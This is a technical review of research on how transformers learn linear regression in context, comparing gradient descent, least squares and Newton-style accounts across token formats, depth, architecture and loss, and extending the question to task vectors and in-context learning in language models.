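In both papers, Hagiwara trained ten models on 5,000 prompts with 50 standard normal inputs each and a noise variance of 0.04. A penalty on the size of some weights encouraged simple solutions. The training target was the least-squares prediction instead of a label. This probably has little effect on which predictor is best, because ridge regression and least squares give nearly the same predictions with so little noise and 50 examples. But it gives the model a cleaner signal than training on labels would.

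To test for the constructed division, Hagiwara measured whether 1/V was correlated with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer. The results over the ten runs were:

| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest test error | 0.00063 | 0.000058 |
| Correlation in the run with the lowest error | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Highest test error | 0.0027 | 0.0032 |

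Least squares by layer normalization therefore has a general construction, but trained models learned it in some runs at most. The best run without a mask probably used another method. With a mask, a run with a correlation of only 0.35 still had an error below 0.0001. Hagiwara concludes that other solutions exist.

The most detailed analysis covers the best masked run. A regression on its outputs recovered the three terms of the least-squares formula with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003. This confirms that the model learned its training target, but doesn't show how the model computes it. Internally, the query's token supplied the correct slope, as in the construction, but the model also used the other 50 tokens to correct the constant, which the construction doesn't do.

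With the best step size, four steps of gradient descent reached an error of 0.000061 on this task, practically the same as the best model's. The data are easy for gradient descent because there is only one slope to find and V is always close to 1. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for four steps, so the small size of the model may have favoured division. Larger models might learn gradient descent instead.

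### Behaviour on misleading prompts

Algorithms that agree on ordinary prompts can differ on unusual ones. Anwar and colleagues altered the examples in prompts so that one model or solver would give a particular wrong answer, then checked whether another gave the same wrong answer. If both process the examples the same way, both should give it.

They compared their stacked linear layer, interleaved GPT-2 style models of several depths, and ordinary least squares, all on noiseless tasks. The misleading prompts transferred as follows:

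- **From the linear layer to GPT-2 style models:** the errors increased, but the predictions did not move to the intended wrong answer at any depth.
- **Between least squares and GPT-2 style models:** agreement weakened as the intended answer became more unusual. Prompts that misled the transformers produced much larger differences than prompts that misled least squares, which some of the transformers followed fairly closely.
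- **Between GPT-2 style models with different random seeds:** transfer was good with three or six layers and became progressively worse in deeper models.

The second result limits the claim that these transformers implement least squares. They approximate it on data like their training data, but they have weaknesses that least squares doesn't share. The low error Garg and colleagues found on typical prompts is therefore compatible with the poor transfer Anwar and colleagues found with prompts that training almost never produces.

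The first result can't be attributed to the token format, because the architecture and the loss change with it. The third result also calls for caution, because even models with the same format, architecture and training can give different predictions on misleading prompts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't reveal mechanisms. Poor transfer could mean that the models use different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

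### The findings side by side

The table lists the main experiments. "Linear" means linear attention, and "GPT-2 style" means softmax attention with feed-forward networks and a causal mask.

| Study | Format | Model | Loss | Label noise | Main test | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | interleaved | GPT-2 style, 12 layers | every position | none | error on ordinary prompts | least squares |
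| Akyürek and colleagues | interleaved | softmax, 1 to 16 layers | every position | none or varied | predictions and implied weights | least squares in deep models, ridge regression with noise |
| *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* | interleaved | GPT-2 style, 12 layers | every position | mostly none | readout from each layer | a second-order method such as iterative Newton |
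| Anwar and colleagues | interleaved | GPT-2 style, several depths | every position | none | misleading prompts | neither one gradient step nor exact least squares |
| Anwar and colleagues | stacked | linear, 1 layer | final query | none | misleading prompts | one gradient step |
| Vladymyrov and colleagues | stacked | linear, 1 to 7 layers | final query | different in each prompt | error and learned weights | gradient descent that adapts to the noise |
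| Hagiwara, without mask | stacked | linear with layer normalization, 2 layers | final query, least-squares target | low | error and internal division | least squares, with the constructed division clear in 2 of 10 runs |
| Hagiwara, with mask | stacked | linear with layer normalization, 2 layers | final query, least-squares target | low | error and internal division | least squares, with the constructed division clear in 2 of 10 runs |

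## Does token format explain the disagreement between gradient descent and least squares?

Token format probably explains very little of the disagreement. A model that receives inputs and labels as separate tokens needs roughly one extra layer, which is decisive for a one-layer model but hardly matters for a twelve-layer one. Interleaved models also come closer to least squares despite needing that layer, the opposite of what we would expect if format were responsible. Depth and architecture are better explanations, although existing experiments don't fully separate their effects from those of format.

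### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong hypothesis is that format determines the algorithm, so a model trained on stacked tokens would learn gradient descent and one trained on interleaved tokens would learn least squares, whatever else the researchers changed. The weak hypothesis is that format only affects how many layers remain for regression after the model has joined each input to its output, and which training loss is convenient.

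A brief search found no paper that argues for or tests either hypothesis. Both come from comparing the studies' designs. In the main experiments, from Garg and colleagues to Hagiwara, every interleaved model has softmax attention and a loss at every position, and every stacked model has linear attention and a loss on the final query. This is **confounding**, where several possible causes change together, so comparing the results can't separate their effects. The pattern probably arises because researchers who want proofs choose stacked tokens and a small linear model, while those who want to imitate a language model choose separate tokens and GPT-2.

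Researchers who discuss conflicting results tend to give reasons other than token format. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* points to depth, because the proofs that gradient descent is optimal apply to a single layer. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, list softmax attention, causal masks, feed-forward networks and layer normalization as differences between the models studied in theory and standard transformers. They add that a model may be able to express an algorithm but fail to learn it.

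### What one layer is worth

The running example shows how much a copying layer could matter. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are 2.62 and 0.38, and their ratio, the **condition number**, is about 6.9. Gradient descent with a fixed step converges fastest here when η = 4/3. Each step then multiplies the error in the weights by the matrix

```
R = I − (2/3) XᵀX = [ −1/3  −2/3 ]        R² = (5/9) I
                    [ −2/3   1/3 ]
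```

Two steps therefore multiply the error by exactly 5/9, and a single step multiplies it by at most 0.745. It takes 16 steps to guarantee an error below 1% of its initial size, since (5/9)⁸ is about 0.9%.

Iterative Newton can start from the same point by using (2/3)I as its first guess at the inverse matrix. Its remaining error is then R, and each iteration squares it, giving R², R⁴, R⁸ and R¹⁶. Four iterations produce exactly the same weights as 16 gradient steps, and both methods predict −0.991 for the query. (Starting from a multiple of XᵀX instead, as in the comparison of Newton's method with GPT-2 layers, adds some slow iterations at the beginning.)

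Suppose a model has five layers and each layer performs one step of its method. An interleaved model has to use one of those layers for copying.

| Use of the five layers | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|
| Stacked tokens, five gradient steps | 23% |
| Interleaved tokens, copying and four gradient steps | 31% |
| Interleaved tokens, copying and four Newton iterations | 0.9% |

Losing one layer to copying increases the error bound by about a third. Switching from gradient descent to Newton's method reduces it by a factor of 34, so the copying layer can't account for the difference between the two methods.

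The gap widens as the condition number grows:

| Condition number | Largest error factor per gradient step | Gradient steps for 1% | Newton iterations for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.091 | 2 | 1 |
| 6.9 (running example) | 0.745 | 16 | 4 |
| 34 | 0.943 | 79 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 231 | 8 |

A condition number of 34 is typical for 40 standard normal examples in 20 dimensions, the setting of Garg and colleagues. A stacked model with twelve layers could take 12 plain gradient steps, which leave up to 49% of the error in the direction that converges slowest. An interleaved model with the same number of layers could take 11, which leave up to 52%. Both results are far from least squares, which would leave none of this error.

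The weak hypothesis does better for very shallow models. A single linear-attention layer takes one gradient step on stacked tokens but predicts zero on interleaved ones. Two layers take two steps on stacked tokens and one on interleaved ones. So format can determine whether a small model works at all, but that is a different question from whether the model implements gradient descent or least squares.

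### The same format with different algorithms

The strong hypothesis fails because models with the same token format have learned different algorithms. The two-layer interleaved network of von Oswald and colleagues matched a single gradient step, while the two-layer interleaved model in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* came close to ridge regression. The second model used softmax attention in both layers, feed-forward networks and 512 numbers per token, and its prompts contained 16 noisy examples in 8 dimensions.

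The number of layers can't explain that result. If one layer copied and the other took a gradient step, even the best step size would leave about 38% of the error with 15 examples, while ridge regression leaves about 2%. A layer in this model must therefore do more than a layer of linear attention. The feed-forward networks are a plausible reason, because they can combine numbers that attention has gathered in the same token, but the experiment didn't test the model without them.

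The same study also changed which algorithm the models learned by varying only the training data, with the format, architecture and loss held fixed. It drew the true weights from a fixed set of M vectors and varied M between models. When M was 128 or less, the fully trained models behaved like a predictor that averages the M vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well. When M was 362 or more, they approximated ridge regression.

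Training length can also matter. With M = 128, the model's error on new weight vectors was lowest after 14,700 of the 150,000 training steps. Its predictions first moved toward ridge regression and later toward the stored vectors, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a different algorithm.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* compares its transformer with an LSTM trained in the same way, which isolates the effect of network type better than most comparisons do. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. The LSTM had about as much error as Newton's method after only five iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent does when it processes the examples one by one. Interleaved tokens and an every-position loss are therefore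 not enough to produce least squares.

Stacked tokens are just as flexible. He et al. varied the number of heads in a single softmax layer with stacked tokens. With one head, the model learned a kernel regressor, which predicts from a weighted average of the labels, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. It learned something close to a gradient step on centred inputs when it had two or more heads. Deeper models with stacked tokens go beyond plain gradient descent, as GD++ shows, and Hagiwara trained small models with stacked tokens that reproduce least squares predictions.

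The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that token format determines the algorithm for a given architecture and training procedure. But this claim doesn't explain why the published results differ, because the architectures and training procedures also differ.

### Depth and architecture

Depth is the strongest alternative explanation for the disagreement because it has a similar effect in both formats. As layers were added, Akyürek and colleagues' models with interleaved tokens moved toward least squares, and von Oswald and colleagues' models with stacked tokens went from matching one step of gradient descent to having almost no error.

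With enough depth, gradient descent and least squares are also compatible descriptions, because gradient descent from zero weights reaches the least-squares solution. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any precision, and ridge regression without a penalty is least squares. For well-behaved data, the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with the required precision. The paper that compares transformers with Newton's method describes these constructions as based on gradient descent.

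Depth alone doesn't explain the results with GPT-2 style models. Twelve plain gradient steps are too few, so the model needs a method that converges faster. GD++ is one such method, and it works with linear attention, so fast convergence doesn't require softmax. Vladymyrov and colleagues count GD++ as gradient descent, while the Newton comparison cites the same work as support for second-order methods.

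If anything, softmax attention should make exact least squares harder. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer of single-head softmax attention can't exactly square its inputs, and both gradient descent and Newton's method depend on exact products. In a separate test, two-layer transformers learned to move numbers between tokens or apply a linear map with a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸, but even an eight-layer model reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

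They also trained transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. At first, each added layer reduced the error more than a gradient descent step does. The error then leveled off at around 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent kept reducing the error to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

Training, and not just softmax, could cause this plateau. When Liu and colleagues trained architectures that can multiply exactly, the error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵ under standard training. With a procedure that reduced random variation in the gradients, a three-layer linear-attention model learned a gradient step almost to machine precision. Imprecision is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a model is running. Softmax's difficulty with exact products would also be barely noticeable at the errors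 Garg and colleagues report.

### The training loss

Interleaved tokens make it easy to use a loss at every position. For that loss to explain the disagreement, it would have to favour least squares more than a final-query loss does. The expected errors for noiseless examples provide a test. After i examples in 20 dimensions, least squares leaves a fraction 1 − i/20 of the error, and none once i reaches 20, while the best single gradient step leaves 21/(i + 21).

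| Predictor | Final-query loss, 40 examples | Every-position loss, average over 1 to 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, best step size for each length | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0.24 |
| Advantage of least squares | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Least squares improves on one gradient step by a similar amount under the final-query loss and the every-position loss. (If the model had to use the same step size at every length, the gradient step would do slightly worse under the every-position loss, and the advantage of least squares would be larger there.) A stacked layer trained on the final query would therefore reach a lower loss with least squares, and it learns only one gradient step because it can't do more.

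The loss has a clearer effect on what researchers can observe. In the experiments with M stored weight vectors, the third, fourth and fifth predictions contributed most to the measure that separated ridge regression from averaging the stored vectors. A study that scores only a query after 16 examples would miss most of that difference. The every-position loss could also affect which method a deep model learns, because the model has to handle short and long contexts with the same weights. Testing this would need an experiment.

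### Different algorithms with nearly the same predictions

Some of the disagreement may come from data on which the algorithms barely differ, as can happen when the labels are noisy. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and a noise variance of 100, five times the variance of the true labels, the best gradient step leaves about 75% of the error and ridge regression leaves about 74%. A model trained on such data could match either algorithm.

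Gradient descent and least squares are also hard to tell apart when the inputs are well-conditioned. In Hagiwara's one-dimensional task, four gradient steps were as accurate as the best trained model because the input variance V was always close to 1. A gradient step of size 1 multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − V. If V = 0.8, four steps leave 0.16% of that error, too little to distinguish the result from division by V. If V = 0.1, four steps leave 66%, while the division is still exact. Even in the original data, the match depended on the step size. Raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the error of gradient descent from 0.000061 to 0.0021.

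Another test is to change the scale of the labels. Least squares and gradient descent from zero weights are both linear in the labels, so labels ten times as large make the predictions ten times as large and the squared error 100 times as large. When Liu and colleagues tried this with a 12-layer transformer, keeping the input distribution fixed, the model's squared error increased by a factor of about 10⁸. The model was therefore not using either method outside the range of its training data, however closely it matched them within that range.

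Misleading examples can separate the algorithms more directly. Anwar and colleagues prove that changing one label is enough to make a trained linear-attention layer give almost any chosen answer, and they note that least squares has a similar weakness. Vulnerability alone therefore doesn't identify the algorithm, but the size of the required change does. Suppose that an attacker wants the prediction 5 for the query in the running example and can change only y_2:

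| Changed label | One gradient step, η = 1 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| y_2 = 10 | 5 | 8 |
| y_2 = 7 | 3.5 | 5 |

If a model outputs 5 for only one of these two prompts, we learn something about it that its average error on ordinary prompts would not show.

### The missing experiment

A factorial experiment would settle most of these questions. It trains a model for every combination of the variables, so that researchers can see the effect of each one while the others stay fixed. A reasonable version would cross four:

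- **Format:** stacked or interleaved tokens.
- **Architecture:** linear attention, softmax attention, or softmax attention with feed-forward networks.
- **Depth:** 1, 2, 3, 4 or 12 layers.
- **Loss:** final query or every position.

That gives 60 combinations, or 600 training runs with ten random seeds each. The two-layer models with stored weight vectors took three to four hours each on Google's TPU chips, so 600 runs of that size would take roughly 2,000 TPU hours. The twelve-layer models would take longer.

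A causal mask normally comes with interleaved tokens and a loss at every position, so its effect could be confused with theirs. Researchers could leave the mask out of every condition and compute the every-position loss from shortened copies of each prompt, each ending in an unanswered query. Width, noise, the number of training prompts and the distribution of the true weights should also stay fixed. Stacked tokens don't require position codes, but the model should have them in both formats to keep the comparison consistent.

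A control with a fixed copying layer would help to interpret any effect of format. The control model reads interleaved tokens, but its first layer is fixed with weights that join each pair. If it performs like a stacked model and the ordinary interleaved model doesn't, the difficulty is in learning to copy. If both interleaved models perform worse than the stacked model, something else about the format matters, such as the extra tokens that remain after copying.

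The measurements should include the weights that each model effectively applies to the query, since average error can't show which algorithm a model uses. Researchers could compare these weights with those of gradient descent, GD++, iterative Newton, ridge regression and least squares, on prompts with condition numbers from about 1 to 100. The directions of high and low variance should change from prompt to prompt, so that a fixed preconditioner can't correct for them. Scaled labels and misleading examples would test behaviour outside the training range. Researchers need to report results for every seed because Anwar and colleagues found that deep models with identical designs can respond differently to misleading prompts.

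The competing explanations predict different outcomes:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Format determines the algorithm | Stacked models resemble gradient descent and interleaved models least squares at every depth, with either loss and any architecture |
| Copying uses up a layer | Interleaved models with L + 1 layers behave like stacked models with L |
| The training loss determines the algorithm | The difference between formats disappears when both use the same loss |
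| Depth determines the algorithm | Models in both formats move from one gradient step toward least squares as layers are added |
| Architecture determines the algorithm | Adding softmax or feed-forward networks changes the algorithm in both formats |

Several of these could be true together. For example, von Oswald and colleagues couldn't train two linear layers on interleaved tokens but succeeded when the first layer used a softmax, so format might matter only for linear attention. A factorial design can detect such combinations, which changing one variable at a time from a single starting point may miss.

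Dong and colleagues ran a useful part of the experiment by training linear-attention models of up to three layers on both formats. The "half-step" they found in the first interleaved layer supports the idea that copying uses up most of a layer, at least in their restricted model. They didn't test softmax, feed-forward networks or an every-position loss. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* compares ready-made pairs with plain tokens in a related task, but the number of heads and the source of order change along with the format. Hagiwara leaves other prompt formats for future work. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that crosses format with architecture, depth and loss.

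Two of the 60 combinations would be especially informative: a 12-layer GPT-2 style model trained on stacked tokens, and a 12-layer linear-attention model trained on interleaved tokens. Present evidence suggests that both would come close to least squares on ordinary noiseless prompts, if the linear model can be trained at all. If the stacked GPT-2 style model instead stayed near plain gradient descent, the case against the strong hypothesis would need re-examining.

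## Do these findings carry over to the prompts of language models?

The findings carry over only in part. Experiments on language models have found counterparts to two steps from the regression models: combining each input with its label, and mixing several examples in one token. There is much less evidence that language models then run gradient descent or least squares on the examples. Many prompts don't require either, because the model already learned the answers in training.

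### How text prompts differ from regression prompts

In "chat → cat", the label comes two tokens after the input, but the input in "United States → Washington" takes up at least two tokens by itself. A layer that copies from a fixed distance, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, would therefore often copy an arrow or half a name. A language model needs another way to match inputs with labels, such as using the separators or the words themselves.

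Words also have no fixed slots for inputs and labels, so "cat" can be an input in one prompt and a label in the next. Regression models train only on prompts laid out like the test prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text, which seldom consists of labelled pairs. The weights w also change with every regression prompt, but the French word for "cat" is the same in every translation prompt.

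### What the blank token does in the arrow format

The arrow format includes one of these features, the separator. For this format, Dong and colleagues prove a counterpart to their theorem for interleaved prompts. What changes is the matrix D of position scores, which now has three parts:

- **Joining** works within each pair, as in interleaved prompts, and moves the query to the final token.
- **Rescaling** multiplies each arrow token by a constant. This does nothing in the first layer, where the arrow tokens are still blank.
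- **Mixing** writes a weighted sum of all the examples into each arrow token.

After the first layer, arrow token i therefore contains

```
input slots:   α_1 Σ_j β_ji x_j
label slots:   α_2 Σ_j β_ji y_j
```

The weights β_ji depend only on the positions of the tokens. If α_1 = α_2, the mixture is itself a correct example.

Take α_1 = α_2 = 1. Let the first arrow in the running example subtract the second example from the first, the second arrow stay blank and the third add both examples. The nine tokens then change as follows:

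```
before              x_1   →  y_1  x_2   →  y_2  x_q   →   blank
first coordinate     1    0   0    1    0   0    0    0    0
second coordinate    0    0   0    1    0   0    1    0    0
label                0    0   2    0    0   1    0    0    0

after               x_1   →  y_1  x_2   →  y_2  x_q   →   blank
first coordinate     1    0   1    1    0   1    0    2    0
second coordinate    0   −1   0    1    0   1    0    1    1
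label                2    1   2    1    0   1    0    3    0
```

The first arrow now holds the input (0, −1) with the label 1, and the third holds (2, 1) with the label 3. Both pairs fit the true weights (2, −1).

In a two-layer model with uncorrelated inputs and no inner products between inputs in the first layer, Dong and colleagues prove a condition for the best mixing weights. When the weights are arranged in a matrix with one row per example and one column per arrow, the rows must be orthogonal and equal in length, and the query must not enter any mixture. The condition matters because the next layer adds up the products of labels and inputs. A single mixture contains products of labels with the wrong inputs, but under this condition they cancel across the arrows. Here the sum is 1·(0, −1) + 3·(2, 1) = (6, 2), twice the vector (3, 1) that a gradient step needs.

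The theorem has the same weakness as the one for interleaved prompts. The trained matrices are better evidence, since they closely matched the three-part pattern. However, prompts with and without arrows lead to the same error, which leaves unexplained why a model would learn to mix at all. Dong and colleagues suggest that mixtures act as backups. They prove that if training randomly deletes tokens (dropout), the best weights spread each example more evenly over the arrows. Many language models train without dropout, and the proposal that position codes and normalization disturb the tokens enough to have the same effect is still speculative.

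### Why one mixture supports only a rank-one map

As in the test with a linear-attention model, researchers can insert the contents of a language model's last arrow token into a prompt without examples. If the model then performs the task, they call the inserted contents a **task vector**. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector works like a single example made by mixing the original ones.

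If so, its powers are limited. Let x_tv and y_tv be the input and label parts of the mixture. One gradient step gives

```
W' = η y_tv x_tvᵀ
prediction = η y_tv (x_tv·x_query)
```

W' is a **rank-one** matrix, so all its outputs lie on one line, here the line through y_tv. If each label is a single number, the rank can't exceed one anyway, so the test needs vector labels.

Consider a task that swaps two vectors, with the examples (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Kept separate, the examples give the correct matrix in one step:

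```
Σ y_i x_iᵀ = [ 0  1 ]
             [ 1  0 ]
```

Adding them first gives the mixture (1, 1) → (1, 1), whose matrix entries are all 1. This matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), the sum of the right answer, (0, 1), and the unchanged input.

No other rank-one matrix can do the swap exactly. If W maps x to y and y to x, then both vectors lie on W's output line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so y = x or y = −x.

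### The test on bijection tasks

To test the prediction on words, Dong and colleagues merged tasks with their inverses. In one such **bijection task**, the model must turn lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They gave Llama-7B ten examples, either as an ordinary prompt or to extract a task vector. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task | Forward: prompt / vector | Reverse: prompt / vector | Both mixed: prompt / vector |
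|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and capitals | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Present tense and gerund | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present and past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 / 73 |

The letter task is the clearest example, because the ordinary prompt stays at 100% while the task vector falls to about chance between the two cases. For the past tense, the ordinary prompt also loses almost half its accuracy, so much of the difficulty is unrelated to task vectors.

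Dong and colleagues attribute the two exceptions, copying and antonyms, to the permitted cases y = x and y = −x. This explanation doesn't work for a whole vocabulary, because a rank-one matrix can leave only the vectors on one line unchanged, while copying 26 letters with linearly independent vectors requires rank 26.

The same problem affects the one-way tasks. If a model chose its answer from the output of a rank-one map alone, it could produce only two different words, one for each direction along the line. Yet the task vector gives the right answer for 91% of the letters in the forward direction. The later layers must therefore supply the individual letter pairs, which the model learned in training, and the vector probably determines which task they perform.

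That suggests a simpler account of the failures. A vector extracted from a mixed prompt blends "make it a capital" with "make it lowercase" and doesn't indicate which applies to the query. Dong and colleagues report that in the letter task, the model often found the right letter but gave it in the wrong case, as this account would predict. It also explains the exceptions, since "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions.

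A newer experiment in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) points the same way. It trained one fixed vector for each of nine one-way word tasks in GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. For turning gerunds into the present tense, the vector reached 82% on new word pairs, far more than would be possible if it could produce only two answers. On antonyms it reached 42%, compared with 70% for an ordinary prompt with ten examples, so antonyms are not an easy case for every model. Vectors extracted from prompts scored 10% or less on every task, which makes GPT-2 a poor model for testing what extracted vectors can do. The experiment also didn't mix the two directions of a task.

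Dong and colleagues tried to overcome the limit by inserting a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. In Llama-13B, this raised accuracy on bijection tasks by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over inserting a single vector. They attribute the small gain to the causal mask, which lets only the last arrow attend to the whole prompt.

In Llama-13B, too, a task vector is only roughly equivalent to one example. On translation, a task vector with no examples reached 74%, while an ordinary prompt with one example reached 58%. The two were about equal on factual tasks such as naming capitals. The task vector might do better on translation because a mixture of ten examples is a better example than most, but it could also be giving the model something other than an example.

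### Do language models join the pairs?

Dong and colleagues looked for the joining and mixing steps in language models with **saliency maps**. For each link between two tokens, the saliency is the attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, as an absolute value added up over the heads:

```
saliency = Σ_heads | A · ∂L/∂A |
```

A link's strength here is an estimate of how much the loss would change if the link changed slightly. At layer 10, the strongest links to each label came from its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the labels. Inserting a task vector worked best at layer 13. This order is consistent with the model joining each pair first and then mixing information across pairs.

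A saliency map doesn't show what information travels along a link. The link from an input to its label might carry the input word itself, or only a sign that the prompt follows a template. The estimate also holds only for small changes, so it can miss a link that matters only when it is removed entirely, or one of two routes that can replace each other.

Researchers can answer some of these questions by intervening on a model's internal signals. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including past tenses and capital cities. They cut the link between two parts of a prompt by replacing the signals one sends to the other with the corresponding signals from a prompt of random words. In one test, they left only the links from each input to its label, from the labels to the final separator and from the query to the final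 separator. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two.

Within this reduced set of links, corrupting the ones from inputs to labels caused total failure. This is causal evidence that the model joins each input to its label, although the inputs had no other route to the answer in this test. Bakalova and colleagues also treated all the tokens of an input as one unit, so the experiment doesn't show how the model assembles an input from several tokens.

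Two further results differ from the regression models:

- **Links between examples.** On the two difficult tasks, the model also needed links from earlier inputs to later inputs, or from earlier labels to later labels. With these, the selected links recovered at least 90% of normal accuracy with ten examples. Dong and colleagues' joining step has no counterpart, since it moves data only within a pair.
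- **Separators.** Cutting the links through all separators except the last did little harm. Any mixtures in the earlier arrow tokens are therefore largely dispensable in this model.

The mixing step has more direct support. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the combined output vector of the attention heads that carry task information to the last token, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They measured this vector once for the full prompt and once for each example with the others hidden. A weighted sum of the single-example vectors, with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full-prompt vector. When they inserted this sum into a prompt without examples, it recovered most of the full-prompt vector's effect.

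Some additivity is built in because each attention head outputs a weighted sum. The result doesn't confirm the rank-one limit, because the parts being added are already representations of a task rather than raw inputs and labels. The attention weights are also more flexible than in Dong and colleagues' theory. On ordinary prompts, they are mostly larger for recent examples. When some examples are ambiguous, such as those that fit both "copy the word" and "change its letters", attention shifts to the ones that identify the task.

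### What a model can learn from unpaired text

Joining pairs is necessary only if the prompt contains information that the model lacks. In *How In-Context Learning Emerges from Training on Unstructured Data*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the English–Indonesian list "dog anjing, cat kucing, lion singa" followed by another English word. The model translated "elephant" and "tiger" but not "soon", although the examples define the task equally well for all three. This would make sense if the model relied on which words often appear together instead of joining pairs.

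Wibisono and Wang then analysed **continuous bag of words**, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the average of the other words in a sentence. It ignores word order and has no attention. In their setup, every training sentence contains one country with its capital, plus unrelated words. They prove that a model trained on these sentences with a squared loss correctly completes a prompt such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo Peru", as long as the prompt is not too long. The model can predict "Lima" from "Peru" because the two occurred together in training.

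This model learns nothing from the examples, and too many of them make it fail by diluting the query in the average. According to the theorem's formula, the model succeeds with up to three examples and fails with four when there are ten pairs, twenty other words and eight words per sentence. A regression model, in contrast, improves with more examples.

A model can still use the examples in a prompt to identify the task. Suppose a country may be followed by either its capital or its currency. The model can choose correctly if its training sentences contained two pairs of the same kind, because capitals then occurred near other capitals. When training sentences contained at most one pair and the surrounding words gave no clue, the model chose correctly only about half the time.

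Co-occurrence isn't enough when the answer depends on order. Suppose the task is to end each group of letters with the letter that began it, as in "abda, cdec". The answer is b for "bda" and d for "dba", but a model that ignores order can't tell the two apart. For tasks of this kind, Wibisono and Wang prove that the model needs position information, and that unrelated words in the training text should come in blocks rather than scattered among the relevant ones. Layout matters for known pairs too. When a country always opened a training sentence and its capital always closed it, even models that use order failed on a prompt with the pairs side by side.

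### Do language models run gradient descent on their prompts?

The capital-city case also supports a more general objection. A question such as "What is the capital of Germany?" has many plausible continuations, including another question. A few answered questions make clear that an answer should follow, but they don't have to teach the model that the answer is Berlin. In the regression task nothing is ambiguous, but the answer depends on weights that the model can only infer from the prompt. An algorithm that works well for regression may therefore have no role in answering the question about Germany.

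Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, there are transformer weights that carry out gradient descent. The stronger claim is that any model trained on ordinary text learns in context by gradient descent, whatever the task. The regression studies support the weaker claim, but Shen and colleagues argue that this provides little evidence for the stronger one, because the regression models were trained directly on the task they were tested on.

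They also compare von Oswald and colleagues' weights with those of real models. In LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the actual share is far lower. This argument is weak because rotating the token vectors, and the weights to match, fills the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes.

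Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on example order. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order, so the model was not doing exactly this kind of gradient descent.

But a stack of gradient steps under a causal mask does depend on order. In the running example with η = 1, two masked layers predict 0 for the query. If the two examples swap places, the first residual of (1, 1) is zero and the prediction stays at 0.5, however many layers follow. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out the textbook method but not the masked version, which a language model could implement. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning LLaMA's weights and found that the two changed its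 outputs differently. This is evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but not direct evidence against a small regression model that exists only within the activations.

One reply to the general objection is that the toy model was only meant to show one possible mechanism, and von Oswald and colleagues do limit their claim of a mechanistic explanation to regression problems. This is a fair defence of their experiments, and the toy models have suggested steps, such as joining pairs, that researchers could then look for in language models. But evidence that language models themselves use gradient descent then has to come from tests of language models.

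A recent test of this kind suggests that no single description will fit all language models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", gave an example of each, and showed three of the four combinations. The model had to produce the fourth on a new word. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred a wrong ending copied from the most similar example, eight clearly preferred the correct ending, obtained by combining the definitions, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined.

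These prompts contain new information, so a model can't answer from what it stored in training. But passing the test doesn't show whether the model is using one gradient step, least squares, or neither. If each input has a 1 for every property that applies, one gradient step gives the correct second ending twice the score of the copied one, and least squares also returns the correct ending.
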